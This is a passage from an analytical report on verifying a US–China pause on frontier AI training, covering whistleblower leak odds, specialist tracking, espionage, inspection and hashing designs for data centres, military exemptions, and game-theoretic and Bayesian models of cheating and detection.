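1 − (1 − 0.001)^500 ≈ 0.39.

With 50 people it is only about 5 per cent. The individual rate matters just as much as the number of people.

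| People who know | 0.01% a year each | 0.1% a year each | 1% a year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 500 | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

Five hundred people is a reasonable estimate for a programme that trains a leading model from scratch. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' papers and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. A government would need fewer people if it started with a stolen or published model, or if it let AI systems do most of the engineering.

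The 0.1 per cent is an assumption, and nobody has good data to replace it. Beri and Baker's cases can't supply a rate because they include only people who spoke out. Past weapons programmes can't supply one either, because the best-kept secrets never become public, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes. A team that modelled covert AI projects for a scenario about an international agreement still has "substantial uncertainty" about them, according to *additional research for plan a*.

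Iraq's nuclear programme suggests that the true rate can be much lower. If 1,000 of its 7,000 scientists had understood its purpose throughout the nine years it was hidden, each with a 0.1 per cent chance per year of revealing it, the chance of nobody doing so would have been about one in 8,000. Yet no insider is publicly known to have exposed it before the 1991 war. Either very few people understood what they were working on, or those who did were far less willing to talk than a 0.1 per cent yearly chance implies. Some may also have told a foreign agency that kept quiet or didn't believe them.

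The chances are not independent either, because colleagues go through the same vetting, fear the same police and believe the same justification for the work. Suppose there is an even chance that the whole staff is so loyal that nobody will ever talk, and that otherwise each person has a 0.2 per cent chance of talking each year. The average is still 0.1 per cent, and the chance of exposure in the first year falls only from 39 to 32 per cent. Over ten years, independent staff would almost certainly reveal the programme, but in this case the chance of exposure is only about 50 per cent. So an assessor shouldn't assume that a large programme must leak eventually.

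Shared circumstances can also help detection. An accident, or a change of leader, might persuade several people to talk at once.

Automation would remove potential informants, so Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems to refuse illegal research and report it. A government could remove that training, but it would need engineers to do so, and they would then know about the programme.

### When a specialist disappears

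A secret programme would probably recruit people who are already known in their field. So few people have the relevant skills that an intelligence agency could list them and record where each one works, publishes and speaks. It could then look for those who stop appearing in public, much as Flyorov did with American physicists in 1942.

Most researchers who disappeared from public view would have innocent reasons. Researchers join companies that don't publish, become managers, start businesses, fall ill or change fields. Some would go to work for the armed forces on existing models, which most kinds of pause would allow. There seem to be no published figures on how often each happens.

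An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. A country has 10,000 AI specialists, and a secret programme hires 200 of them, all of whom stop publishing. In a normal year, 10 per cent of the other 9,800 also drop out of sight for innocent reasons. The chance that any particular missing specialist has joined the programme is

200 ÷ (200 + 980) ≈ 0.17.

A pause that restricted research would make this much worse, because it would require honest researchers to stop. If 90 per cent of the others stopped publishing, the chance would drop to about 2 per cent. Publications would be most informative before a pause begins, or in fields it doesn't cover.

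A pattern of departures is better evidence of a secret programme than one person's departure. If 20 experts in training very large models left the same few companies within months of each other, and none had a visible new employer, an innocent explanation would be less likely. The other government could then ask where they were, and an honest state could arrange for inspectors to meet them. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets its inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. Baker and colleagues note that interviewees could agree on a false story, but a large group may struggle to tell it convincingly.

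### The danger to people who talk

Whistleblowing is far more dangerous in China or Russia than in the United States, so the American government might learn much less from whistleblowers than the Chinese government would. Between 2010 and 2012 China broke up a network of CIA informants and killed at least a dozen of them, according to American officials quoted by The New York Times. Informants can still be in danger after they leave the country. In 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, was poisoned at his home in England, and the British government blamed Russia.

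Whistleblowing is risky in the United States too. More than half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample, most of whom were American, suffered retaliation, and at least 13 per cent received death threats. Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner went to prison for leaking classified documents. An American who exposed a classified AI programme could expect the same. But they could go to Congress or to a newspaper, whose report would alert the Chinese government.

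Supporters of whistleblowing have three main replies. The first is to offer asylum, which Scher would extend to the whistleblower's family because relatives left behind can be punished. Asylum would help researchers who travel, but a government can keep its most important staff at home.

Rewards could also encourage whistleblowers. The American securities regulator pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A state that broke a pause would probably never pay a fine, so the other members would have to fund the rewards, which would need to be generous. Beri and Baker cite a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Even a reward of that size would be small compared with the cost of a secret programme. However, it would be of little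 use to a whistleblower who couldn't leave.

Governments could also require people to report forbidden research, and Scher would have leaders declare that taking part in it is a serious offence even when a superior orders it. In 1973 the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to tell him about any activities outside the agency's legal charter, and the answers filled almost 700 pages. But those employees were reporting to their own director. A Chinese engineer would need to know that reporting to foreigners was legal, and would have good reason to doubt that assurance if it came from the government running the secret programme.

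The objection is therefore largely right. These measures would narrow the gap between the countries but not close it, so an American assessor should give less weight to the absence of Chinese whistleblowers than a Chinese assessor gives to the absence of American ones. One benefit of the imbalance is that Beijing can more easily trust the United States, because secrets are hard to keep there.

### What Washington and Beijing know about each other

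Neither government has publicly described how well it understands the other's AI work. The public evidence is mostly individual cases that show what each side can do. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, showed that the US National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's servers. Congressional investigators also learned of the military visits to Zhipu's headquarters, but did not explain how.

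A California jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage in January 2026. He had copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. In 2024, American officials said that Chinese state hackers had broken into several American telephone networks. Cases like these are a poor guide to how much spying goes on, because the most successful spies don't get caught. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a study of insider threats, finds that organisations tend to underestimate the number of such threats for this reason.

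The companies that develop AI are probably easier to spy on than a government laboratory. Scher doubts that the companies' security could withstand a well-resourced state. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology, though the company believed the hacker was a private individual. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, add that American and Chinese companies often rent space in the same buildings, especially in South-East Asia. Contractors constantly replace equipment there, and a tenant could tamper with a neighbour's servers. Their article is an opinion piece, and it shows that spying would be easy but doesn't measure how much of it happens.

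Weak security should make it hard for either country to hide the start of a secret programme from the other. Both would have to recruit from companies that foreign spies may already have penetrated, and any spies there would see key people leave and projects stop. The programme would be harder to spy on after moving to a government site. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* argues that such a site would need its own disconnected servers, built from parts that investigators had checked for hidden access, and that its staff would still be the weakest point. The FBI checked the backgrounds of the Manhattan Project's employees, who numbered nearly 129,000 at its peak. The project kept the atomic bomb secret from the American public until 1945, but Soviet spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs were working inside it.

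Poor security also helps governments cheat. A government that can read a rival's plans can often steal its models too, and then needs fewer researchers of its own. If companies improved their security during a pause, as many supporters of a pause want, theft would become harder, but each government would lose one of its best ways of checking on the other.

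## Inspecting declared companies, data centres and military sites

Unlike spies, inspectors work in the open, and they can settle some questions for good, provided that the other government lets them in.

### From declaration to challenge inspection

Most proposals follow the routine of nuclear inspections. A state declares what it has, inspectors count it, and instruments monitor it. Analysts then compare the records with the instruments' measurements, and inspectors visit other places at short notice if there is a discrepancy.

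Baker and colleagues want organisations to declare the large clusters they own and what they use them for. The information about use is far more sensitive, because it would include code, training data and finished models. A list of sites could help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were. A declaration proves nothing by itself, but it makes cheating easier to establish, because inspectors who find an undeclared data centre don't have to show that it trained a forbidden model.

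Inspectors would first check a state's declaration by counting what is on site. A nuclear plant must give the IAEA an itemised list of its material, with the type, quantity, form and exact location. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes a similar list for data centres, covering chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment, but rates it as hard to achieve for now because no international body has the power to demand one. Chips would be easier to account for than plutonium because inspectors could match them to serial numbers one by one, while some plutonium always sticks to pipes or ends up in waste. In 2003 Japan reported that 206 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for at its Tokai reprocessing plant, though nobody seriously suspected theft. A count shows that the listed chips are where the state says they are, but not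 that the list is complete.

After the first count, cameras, seals and guards at the gates keep it up to date. At any later visit,

chips that should be present = chips at the last count + arrivals − removals.

This shows whether chips have left the site, but not what they are computing. To learn that, inspectors need instruments on the power supply or network, or monitoring features in the chips.

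The simplest comparison of records with use adds up computation. If 10,000 H100s ran at 40 per cent of their top speed for 30 days (2.6 × 10^6 seconds), they would perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP.

Suppose the owner declared only enough work to keep them at 36 per cent. The undeclared tenth of the work would come to about 10^24 FLOP, enough for a training run forbidden under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Baker and colleagues expect violations this small to fall within the margin of error of power meters and similar sensors. Inspectors could enforce a limit of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP by adding up totals, but a stricter limit would require them to check individual jobs.

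A challenge inspection covers places that the state didn't declare. It can show whether a suspicious building holds thousands of chips on the day of the visit. It is much less likely to show what the chips were used for the week before, since the operators can delete data in minutes.

A cheat has to get past only one of these steps, so Baker and colleagues treat a system as no better than its weakest part. Perfect monitoring of declared sites would achieve little if nobody could find undeclared ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of verification methods, rates on-site inspection as possible today, though it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. The survey says more demanding audits, with surprise visits, destructive tests on sample chips and monitoring designed to catch active deception, aren't feasible yet.

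### How much should inspectors see?

The main designs differ mostly in how they trade speed against secrecy. Choussat and Khoja propose immediately placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to staff messages, work logs, code and records of chip activity. The inspectors could also question employees and walk around the data centres. Many of the records already exist, because most AI companies save logs of their experiments and record employees' screens and keystrokes for their own purposes. Inspectors could use AI systems to search these records for signs of forbidden work. Choussat and Khoja describe the scheme as low-cost but don't give a figure.

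Letting inspectors read everything would also reveal nearly all of it to a rival. Proponents reply that AI companies leak anyway, through staff who change jobs, published research and theft. This is a fair point about today's companies, but a government that suspects a rival has some of its secrets may still not want to hand over the rest. The United States would lose more than China, because it is ahead. If companies improved their security during a pause, giving inspectors full access would also undo much of the benefit.

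In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that states will insist on secrecy, and that even armies and intelligence agencies may have to prove that they are following the rules. They propose putting purpose-built devices into data centre networks to turn the data passing through them into short codes called hashes. Nobody can work out the data from a hash, but changing the data even slightly produces a different hash, so the owner can't alter the records later without being caught.

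When a claim needed checking, the owner would send the original data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides had built, inspected and guarded together. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the hashes, test it against the rules and release only the result. Harack and colleagues also describe a version that replaces the network devices with *confidential computing*, a security feature of some existing chips that lets several parties run an agreed program on data none of them can see.

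They think engineers could design and install the network devices in as little as several months, but that the whole system would take a few years. The cost is still uncertain. They judge that states couldn't yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort.

Baker and colleagues propose combining six methods, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat all of them: security features in chips, devices that intercept network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. The last three could begin with little preparation. The first three need much more research, and until that is done a determined state could probably get around them. The British government's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a trial with Anthropic to test AI systems privately, but Baker and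 colleagues expect that a capable state could hack current versions of the technology.

Their system covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. The six layers therefore suit the looser proposals for a pause better than the strictest one.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes monitors that engineers could fit to existing data centres within weeks or months, mostly using parts already on sale. He aims to keep their cost below 10 per cent of that of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 per cent. For 100,000 chips at $25,000 each, that would mean less than $250 million, and ideally less than $25 million. These are targets, not estimates, and he published the paper as a working draft so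 that specialists could correct it.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) give a more developed design for one component, a gateway that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre with 100,000 chips or more. They expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months, but nobody has tested one.

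| Design | Access it needs | Readiness | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choussat and Khoja | Offices, data centres, staff and nearly all company records | Could start soon, given political agreement | Almost everything, including research methods |
| Harack and colleagues | Devices in data-centre networks, inspection of the hardware and a shared data centre | A few years | Test results, and where the declared sites are |
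| Baker and colleagues | Declarations, monitored chips and contact with staff | Staff-based checks soon, technical ones after much more research | Test results, plus whatever staff reveal |
| Cankaya | Guarded buildings, devices on cables and a sealed room at each site | Weeks or months to install, but nobody has built the whole system | Hashes and test results |

The last column assumes that the devices work as intended. If one had a flaw that only the rival knew about, the rival might learn far more.

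### One training run from start to finish

Suppose Scher and colleagues' treaty is in force, and a company in Shanghai wants to train a medical model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP. This is half the treaty's limit, but fifty times the threshold above which a run needs approval and monitoring. The run would take about two weeks on 1,000 H100s. American inspectors check it using Cankaya's design.

The company first declares its code, its data, the chips it will use and the dates. Engineers isolate the 1,000 chips so that data can enter or leave only through cables that the inspectors monitor. Guards and cameras record everyone who enters the building.

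While the training runs, a simple glass splitter in each cable sends a copy of the signal to an American-made device. The device hashes the traffic and sends the hashes to the inspectors, who keep them. The device can't send anything else unnoticed, because another splitter gives the company a copy of everything leaving it, and the company can recalculate each hash to check it. The company keeps the data and writes a log, which might record that one group of hashes came from a block of training data and another from a saved copy of the half-trained model.

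Weeks later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random and ask for the data behind them. The data stays in the data centre, where it goes to a sealed room with three small groups of computers, one trusted by China, one by the United States and one by a third party. Each group recalculates the hashes. If the data is missing or doesn't match, the company fails the check.

Each group then repeats a short part of the training from a saved copy of the model and checks that it gets the same result. It can also check that the model has the declared size and that the company used only methods the treaty allows. A result leaves the room only if all three groups agree. If everything matches, the inspectors learn only that this sample passed.

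They don't need to check every record. If a share *p* of the records is false and the inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With 300 checks, inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of catching a company that had falsified 1 per cent of its records. For the same chance of catching one that had falsified 0.1 per cent, they would need about 3,000 checks. These numbers don't grow with the data centre, so a large one takes less work to check relative to its size. But at a site with 100,000 H100s, falsifying 1 per cent of the records could hide the work of 1,000 chips, which could perform 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days and break the strictest limit. Falsifying 0.1 per cent would hide too little computing to break that limit in the same time. These figures hold only if a check always exposes a false record, which nobody has yet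 shown.

Training is also harder to monitor than Cankaya's worked example, in which a finished model answers a user's request. In that case, engineers can isolate a few hundred chips and easily record the text going in and out. During training, chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data, so inspectors would have to isolate the entire cluster or tap its internal cables. Engineers don't yet know whether they could tap the cables cheaply at scale.

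Repeating the training exactly is difficult too, because different chips and software round numbers differently. The company would have to record its settings in detail. Even then, a mismatch might come from a hardware fault, so the two governments would need to agree on how to tell a fault from a lie.

Cankaya expects distrust of electronics to be the hardest problem to solve. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronic devices that two rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple ones. In his design, each side therefore uses its own computers and the two sides compare results. The only parts both must trust are components such as glass splitters, which either side can examine under a microscope.

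*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a different doubt about all such schemes, because no test can identify harmful AI systems as reliably as earlier tests could distinguish banned missiles from permitted ones. This is a serious problem for an agreement that bans "dangerous" models, but it matters less for a pause based on computation, because inspectors would only have to establish how large a run was and which methods it used.

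### How inspection treaties worked in practice

The IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol in 1997, after it had missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme. The protocol requires states to declare much more of their nuclear industry and lets inspectors visit places beyond the declared nuclear plants. Inspectors usually give 24 hours' notice, or two hours to see another building at a site they are already visiting. Under *managed access*, the state may restrict what they see to protect commercial or security secrets, but it must then try to answer their questions in some other way.

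More than 140 states have brought the Additional Protocol into force, but joining is voluntary. Iran applied it from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021, and stopped both times during disputes over its nuclear programme. Access can also be slow. Iran let inspectors into its Parchin military site twice in 2005, then refused requests from 2012 onwards and did extensive building work there. In 2015 Iranian staff took samples at the site while the International Atomic Energy Agency monitored them. The laboratory found two particles of processed uranium, too few to show what had happened, and a computer cluster would leave even less physical evidence.

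New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited long-range nuclear weapons. Each missile had its own identification number, and the two countries exchanged lists of missiles twice a year. Each country could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile, and their hosts showed them its warheads under covers, so the inspectors could count the warheads without learning how they worked.

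The two countries carried out 328 inspections, including many after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The pandemic halted the inspections in March 2020. In August 2022, during the war in Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Rivals can therefore inspect each other's most sensitive bases for years, but a political dispute can suddenly end that access.

Choussat and Khoja cite American and Russian warhead inspections under New START as a precedent for their scheme, but the treaty supports only part of it. Its inspectors could count the warheads on a missile without learning how to build them, whereas inspectors with access to an AI company's code would learn how to build its product.

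Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused state can't refuse. The treaty's executive council can block the visit only with a three-quarters majority. But the accused state may cover equipment, put away papers and shut down computers before inspectors see the site, and up to 108 hours can pass between their arrival in the country and their entry to the site.

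No member has ever demanded one of these inspections, even though several governments accused Syria of hiding chemical weapons after it joined in 2013. A government that demands one may have to reveal its sources, will look foolish if inspectors find nothing, and may face a demand in return. In Syria, inspectors relied mostly on routine visits and special investigations instead. An AI agreement could reduce the embarrassment by giving each side a fixed number of short-notice visits a year, as New START did, so that a visit wouldn't amount to an accusation.

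The delay would also have to be shorter than 108 hours (four and a half days), because a site with 10,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in less than three days. A slow inspection might still catch a large site, because nobody can quickly remove thousands of chips and their cooling equipment under satellite surveillance.

### Four ways to treat military computers

Military sites are the hardest to inspect because they hold secrets about much more than AI. A computer that recognises targets may hold lists of those targets and the intelligence used to select them, and even its location may be secret. But exempting military computers from a pause would give each government an obvious place to keep developing AI.

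The simplest option is to exempt military sites from inspection. Each government would promise that its armed forces were following the rules, and nobody would check. The American version of the Additional Protocol offers a precedent, since it lets the United States exclude anything of direct national security significance. An unlimited exemption would make a pause agreement far easier to sign, but a government could then put any forbidden project under military control.

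Negotiators could instead cap the exempt computing power. If each country could keep 10,000 H100-equivalents away from inspectors, its exemption would be 625 times the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, the exempt chips could exceed most of the proposed limits on training within a year.

| Limit on training runs | Time 10,000 H100s would need to reach it | Number of H100s that would need a full year |
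|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.9 days | 79 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 790 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 290 days | 7,900 |
| 10^27 FLOP | Nearly 8 years | 79,000 |

An exemption of this size would make a limit of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP meaningless for governments. It would keep them well below a limit of 10^27 FLOP, at least at first. But after three years of efficiency gains at the historical rate, the exempt chips could achieve in about 107 days what now takes 10^27 FLOP. The cap on exempt chips would therefore have to fall each year, and armies would resist giving up chips already built into their systems.

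A cap works only if somebody counts the chips. Inspectors could adapt methods from New START to do this without seeing the work. The army could cover screens and labels, disconnect the machines and let inspectors count the chips in a few racks chosen at random. Or inspectors could count chips on their way into a sealed building and never go inside. Either method would reveal how much computing power the army had at that site, which is a military secret, though revealing it would do less damage than revealing what the army computes. A count wouldn't show whether the chips were training a new model, so it would be enough only if the cap were too low for a forbidden training run. It also couldn't rule out that the army had more chips elsewhere.

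Managed access would go further by letting inspectors enter the site under escort, with unrelated equipment covered, to install or check monitors like those in civilian data centres. For armies that want to keep locations secret, Harack and colleagues propose studying data centres built in shipping containers. Inspectors would check a container and fit it with monitors, and the army would then move it to a location unknown to them. Research is especially needed on how the monitors could report without revealing that location. Harack and colleagues also advise governments to stop putting AI clusters next to other secret equipment, such as advanced weapons. This would take little effort and make later inspections much easier to accept.

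### Would any great power open such sites?

There is good evidence that no great power would admit rivals to its military computers. The United States kept its national security sites out of the Additional Protocol, and China has never let a rival inspect its nuclear forces. Military AI may be even more sensitive than missiles, because inspecting a targeting system might show an enemy how to defeat it, whereas counting warheads reveals only their number. Harack and colleagues are optimistic about verification at data centres, but they expect only limited verification of AI in weapons, even after five years of serious work.

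The best reply is that inspectors need to see much less than the objection implies. American and Russian officers could visit each other's missile bases because they had only a narrow question to answer and the hosts could hide everything else. Counting the chips in a building is a similarly narrow task, and a hash reveals even less than a covered warhead. Choussat and Khoja would add that governments frightened enough to stop developing AI might accept inspections they would reject today, just as the Soviet Union accepted inspections in the 1980s after refusing them for decades.

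That reply is convincing for counting chips and for looser limits on training. With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, each army could keep thousands of chips without letting foreigners monitor their use. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, each army would have to keep fewer than about 80 uninspected chips to rule out a forbidden training run within a year. No major army would accept so few, so the strictest version of a pause would require foreign monitoring of the military computers that governments most want to keep secret.

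## Deciding whether detection is good enough, and acting on a suspicion

No combination of satellites, informants and inspectors would catch every breach of a pause. Detection can still be good enough if the risk of being caught deters a government from cheating, or if other governments learn of a breach early enough to respond.

### When cheating pays

Let G be what a government gains by cheating undetected, L what it loses if others catch it, and p the chance that they catch it before the secret programme succeeds. Cheating pays on average if (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L, which is the same as

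p < G ÷ (G + L).

If a government gains 10 from cheating undetected (G) and loses 5 if caught (L), cheating is worthwhile as long as the chance of getting caught is below two-thirds. If the penalty rises to 20, that threshold falls to one-third. Severe penalties can therefore make up for mediocre detection, provided the government believes that other governments would impose them.

G depends on what leaders believe about AI. A government that expects a decisive weapon might put G at 100. With L still at 5, it would cheat unless it thought its chance of getting caught was above 95 per cent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives two reasons to doubt that the prize is so large. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from very advanced AI, and other analysts expect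 spies to copy any breakthrough quickly.

G may be negative if a government could lose control of the system. Suppose success is worth 10, the chance of losing control is 15 per cent, and losing control is worth −100. Then G = 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, and a government would expect to lose by cheating even if nobody were watching. If losing control is worth only −20, G is 5.5 and the limit is just over half. The governments most likely to cheat will be the ones that think the risk is small, so persuading leaders that it is large may help a pause as much as better satellites would.

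Fear of losing control also changes what each state wants the other to do. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can each race or pause. They count a safe win as 1 and give racing a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race whose outcome depends little on luck, their formulas give these results:

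| How bad a catastrophe is, compared with how good winning is | What each state prefers |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 times | To race, whatever the other does |
| 1.6 to 8.9 times | To pause if the other pauses, and race if it races |
| More than 8.9 times | To pause, whatever the other does |

Verification matters most in the middle row, where both states want a joint pause but neither wants to pause alone. States become willing to pause at lower levels of fear if the winner's advantage is smaller or success depends more on luck.

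Roussel and colleagues also describe a race in which the leading state is frightened enough to pause alone, while the other keeps going because it sees a chance to overtake. Their model has a single round and no secret cheating, so it can't show how much detection would help.

### The case that racing is a trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue against an American crash programme to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly every mental task. They start from its supporters' assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If so, rivals would have good reason to attack the project before it finished. A system that could defeat a superpower would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge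 would have enormous power over their own country, which would make a coup much easier.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Many people instead call it a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other state does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, disputes that label too.

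In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Let q be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is then worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so holding back is better if

q > 1/9 ≈ 0.11.

On these figures, a state should keep to a pause even if it thinks the other state is probably cheating. Katzke and Futerman say that verification could therefore work even if it were far from perfect.

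This result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, holding back would make sense only if the other state were at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. If it were 12, racing would always be better, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The two sides of this debate disagree mainly about how much a state would gain by racing alone.

Profits along the way also weaken the argument, because each step towards superintelligence is useful and the worst danger may come only at the end. According to Roussel and colleagues, the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) includes such profits in its model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), by another RAND author, Root, finds that adding risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

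Katzke and Futerman's second example gives inspectors a more realistic target. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. If inspections could bring the 20 per cent below 10, the United States would be better off holding back, even though some risk from China would remain.

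Katzke and Futerman are probably too confident about detection. They expect satellites to detect the huge data centres that a superintelligence project would need, but they concede that splitting up training or finding better algorithms could make control harder. They also recognise that inspections can expose military secrets, which the political scientists Coe and Vaynman consider the main reason arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman think states would accept some leaks because the benefit of avoiding a race is so large, but this is plausible only if leaders share their fear of a race.

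### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, expect states to stop each other by force if necessary. As Delaney summarises their argument in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a great power would fear for its survival if a rival alone was about to develop superintelligence, so it would launch cyberattacks on the rival's data centres, or even bomb them and their power supplies. If each side expects sabotage, neither should bother to race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

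Several critics, including Wildeford and Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, question whether governments have enough foresight to act in time. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, in AI Frontiers, answers that security officials will understand the stakes, and that even a state's allies would be alarmed if it let AI systems design their own successors with little supervision.

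Rendall and colleagues give reasons both for and against expecting a government to attack a nuclear-armed rival over its AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking the other over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

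Sabotage also depends on detection, so the threat of it can support verification but not replace it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work, points out that deterrence assumes there is a level of progress that outsiders can recognise and interrupt before it is too late.

The threat could also become more dangerous with time. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect deterrence to slow AI development but not stop it for good. They think deterrence would become dangerously unstable if developers learned to protect their projects from cyberattacks and other sabotage, because only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

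### How much an alarm should change the estimate

A government that is watching for cheats has to decide how seriously to take a warning sign. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that another state is cheating. Its monitoring system catches 80 per cent of cheats, but also raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of honest states. After an alarm, the chance that the state is cheating is

(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.64.

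After silence, it is

(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.02.

The same system leads to very different conclusions if the government starts with a different level of suspicion.

| Chance of cheating before the test | After an alarm | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 64% | 2% |
| 50% | 94% | 17% |

A trusting government and a suspicious one could see the same alarm and reasonably disagree about whether it proved anything. If there were no alarm, the suspicious government would still see a 17 per cent chance that the other state was cheating, but it might keep to the pause anyway. If only half of undetected programmes would succeed, the chance of a successful one would be about 9 per cent, just below the 10 per cent at which the United States would hold back in Katzke and Futerman's second example.

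A second test of the same quality would help a great deal if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. Alarms from both tests would raise a 10 per cent suspicion to 97 per cent, and no alarm from either would lower a 50 per cent suspicion to 4 per cent. But errors are often related, as they would be for satellite images and electricity records. Suppose that an honest state that has set off the first test has a 50 per cent chance of setting off the second, and that a cheating state that has evaded the first has an 80 per cent chance of evading the second. A second alarm would then raise the first suspicion only from 64 per cent after one test to 77 per cent after two, and a second test without an alarm would lower the other only from 17 to 15 per cent. Before combining several reports, an assessor should find out whether they come from the same satellite image or the same informant.

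Repeated checks also make a false alarm likely. If the system checked an honest state every three months, with an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one within five years would be 64 per cent, so an agreement that couldn't survive a false alarm would probably not last.

### Detection against the clock

Detection is useful only if it comes soon enough. If a secret programme faces a 5 per cent chance of detection each month, the chance that somebody finds it within *n* months is

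1 − 0.95^n,

or 46 per cent in one year and 71 per cent in two. That is optimistic by historical standards, because the past weapons programmes suggest a rate closer to 1 per cent a month.

The figure to compare this with is *breakout time*, the time a cheating state needs to turn hidden resources into a decisive gain.

| Breakout time | Detected first, at 1% a month | At 5% a month | At 10% a month |
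|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3% | 14% | 27% |
| 6 months | 6% | 26% | 47% |
| 1 year | 11% | 46% | 72% |
| 2 years | 21% | 71% | 92% |
| 3 years | 30% | 84% | 98% |

With G = 10 and L = 5, a government would decide not to cheat only if it expected at least a two-thirds chance of detection. If the chance of detection is 5 per cent a month, the cumulative chance reaches two-thirds after about 21 months. At 10 per cent a month it takes less than a year, and at 1 per cent about nine years.

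The other states also need time to respond. If confirming a suspicion and agreeing what to do took six months, a programme with a breakout time of one year would have to be found in its first six months. With a 5 per cent chance of detection each month, the chance of finding it by then is only 26 per cent. Negotiators could therefore gain as much by speeding up inspections and decisions as by improving sensors.

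Better detection can also change how a government cheats. Allison and Herzog use the political scientist Vipin Narang's names for three ways of seeking nuclear weapons: hedging (building up abilities within the law), hiding (working in secret) and sprinting (racing openly for the bomb). Strong monitoring encourages hedging. But if monitoring suddenly improves while a state is hiding, the state may give up, or it may sprint because it expects to be caught anyway.

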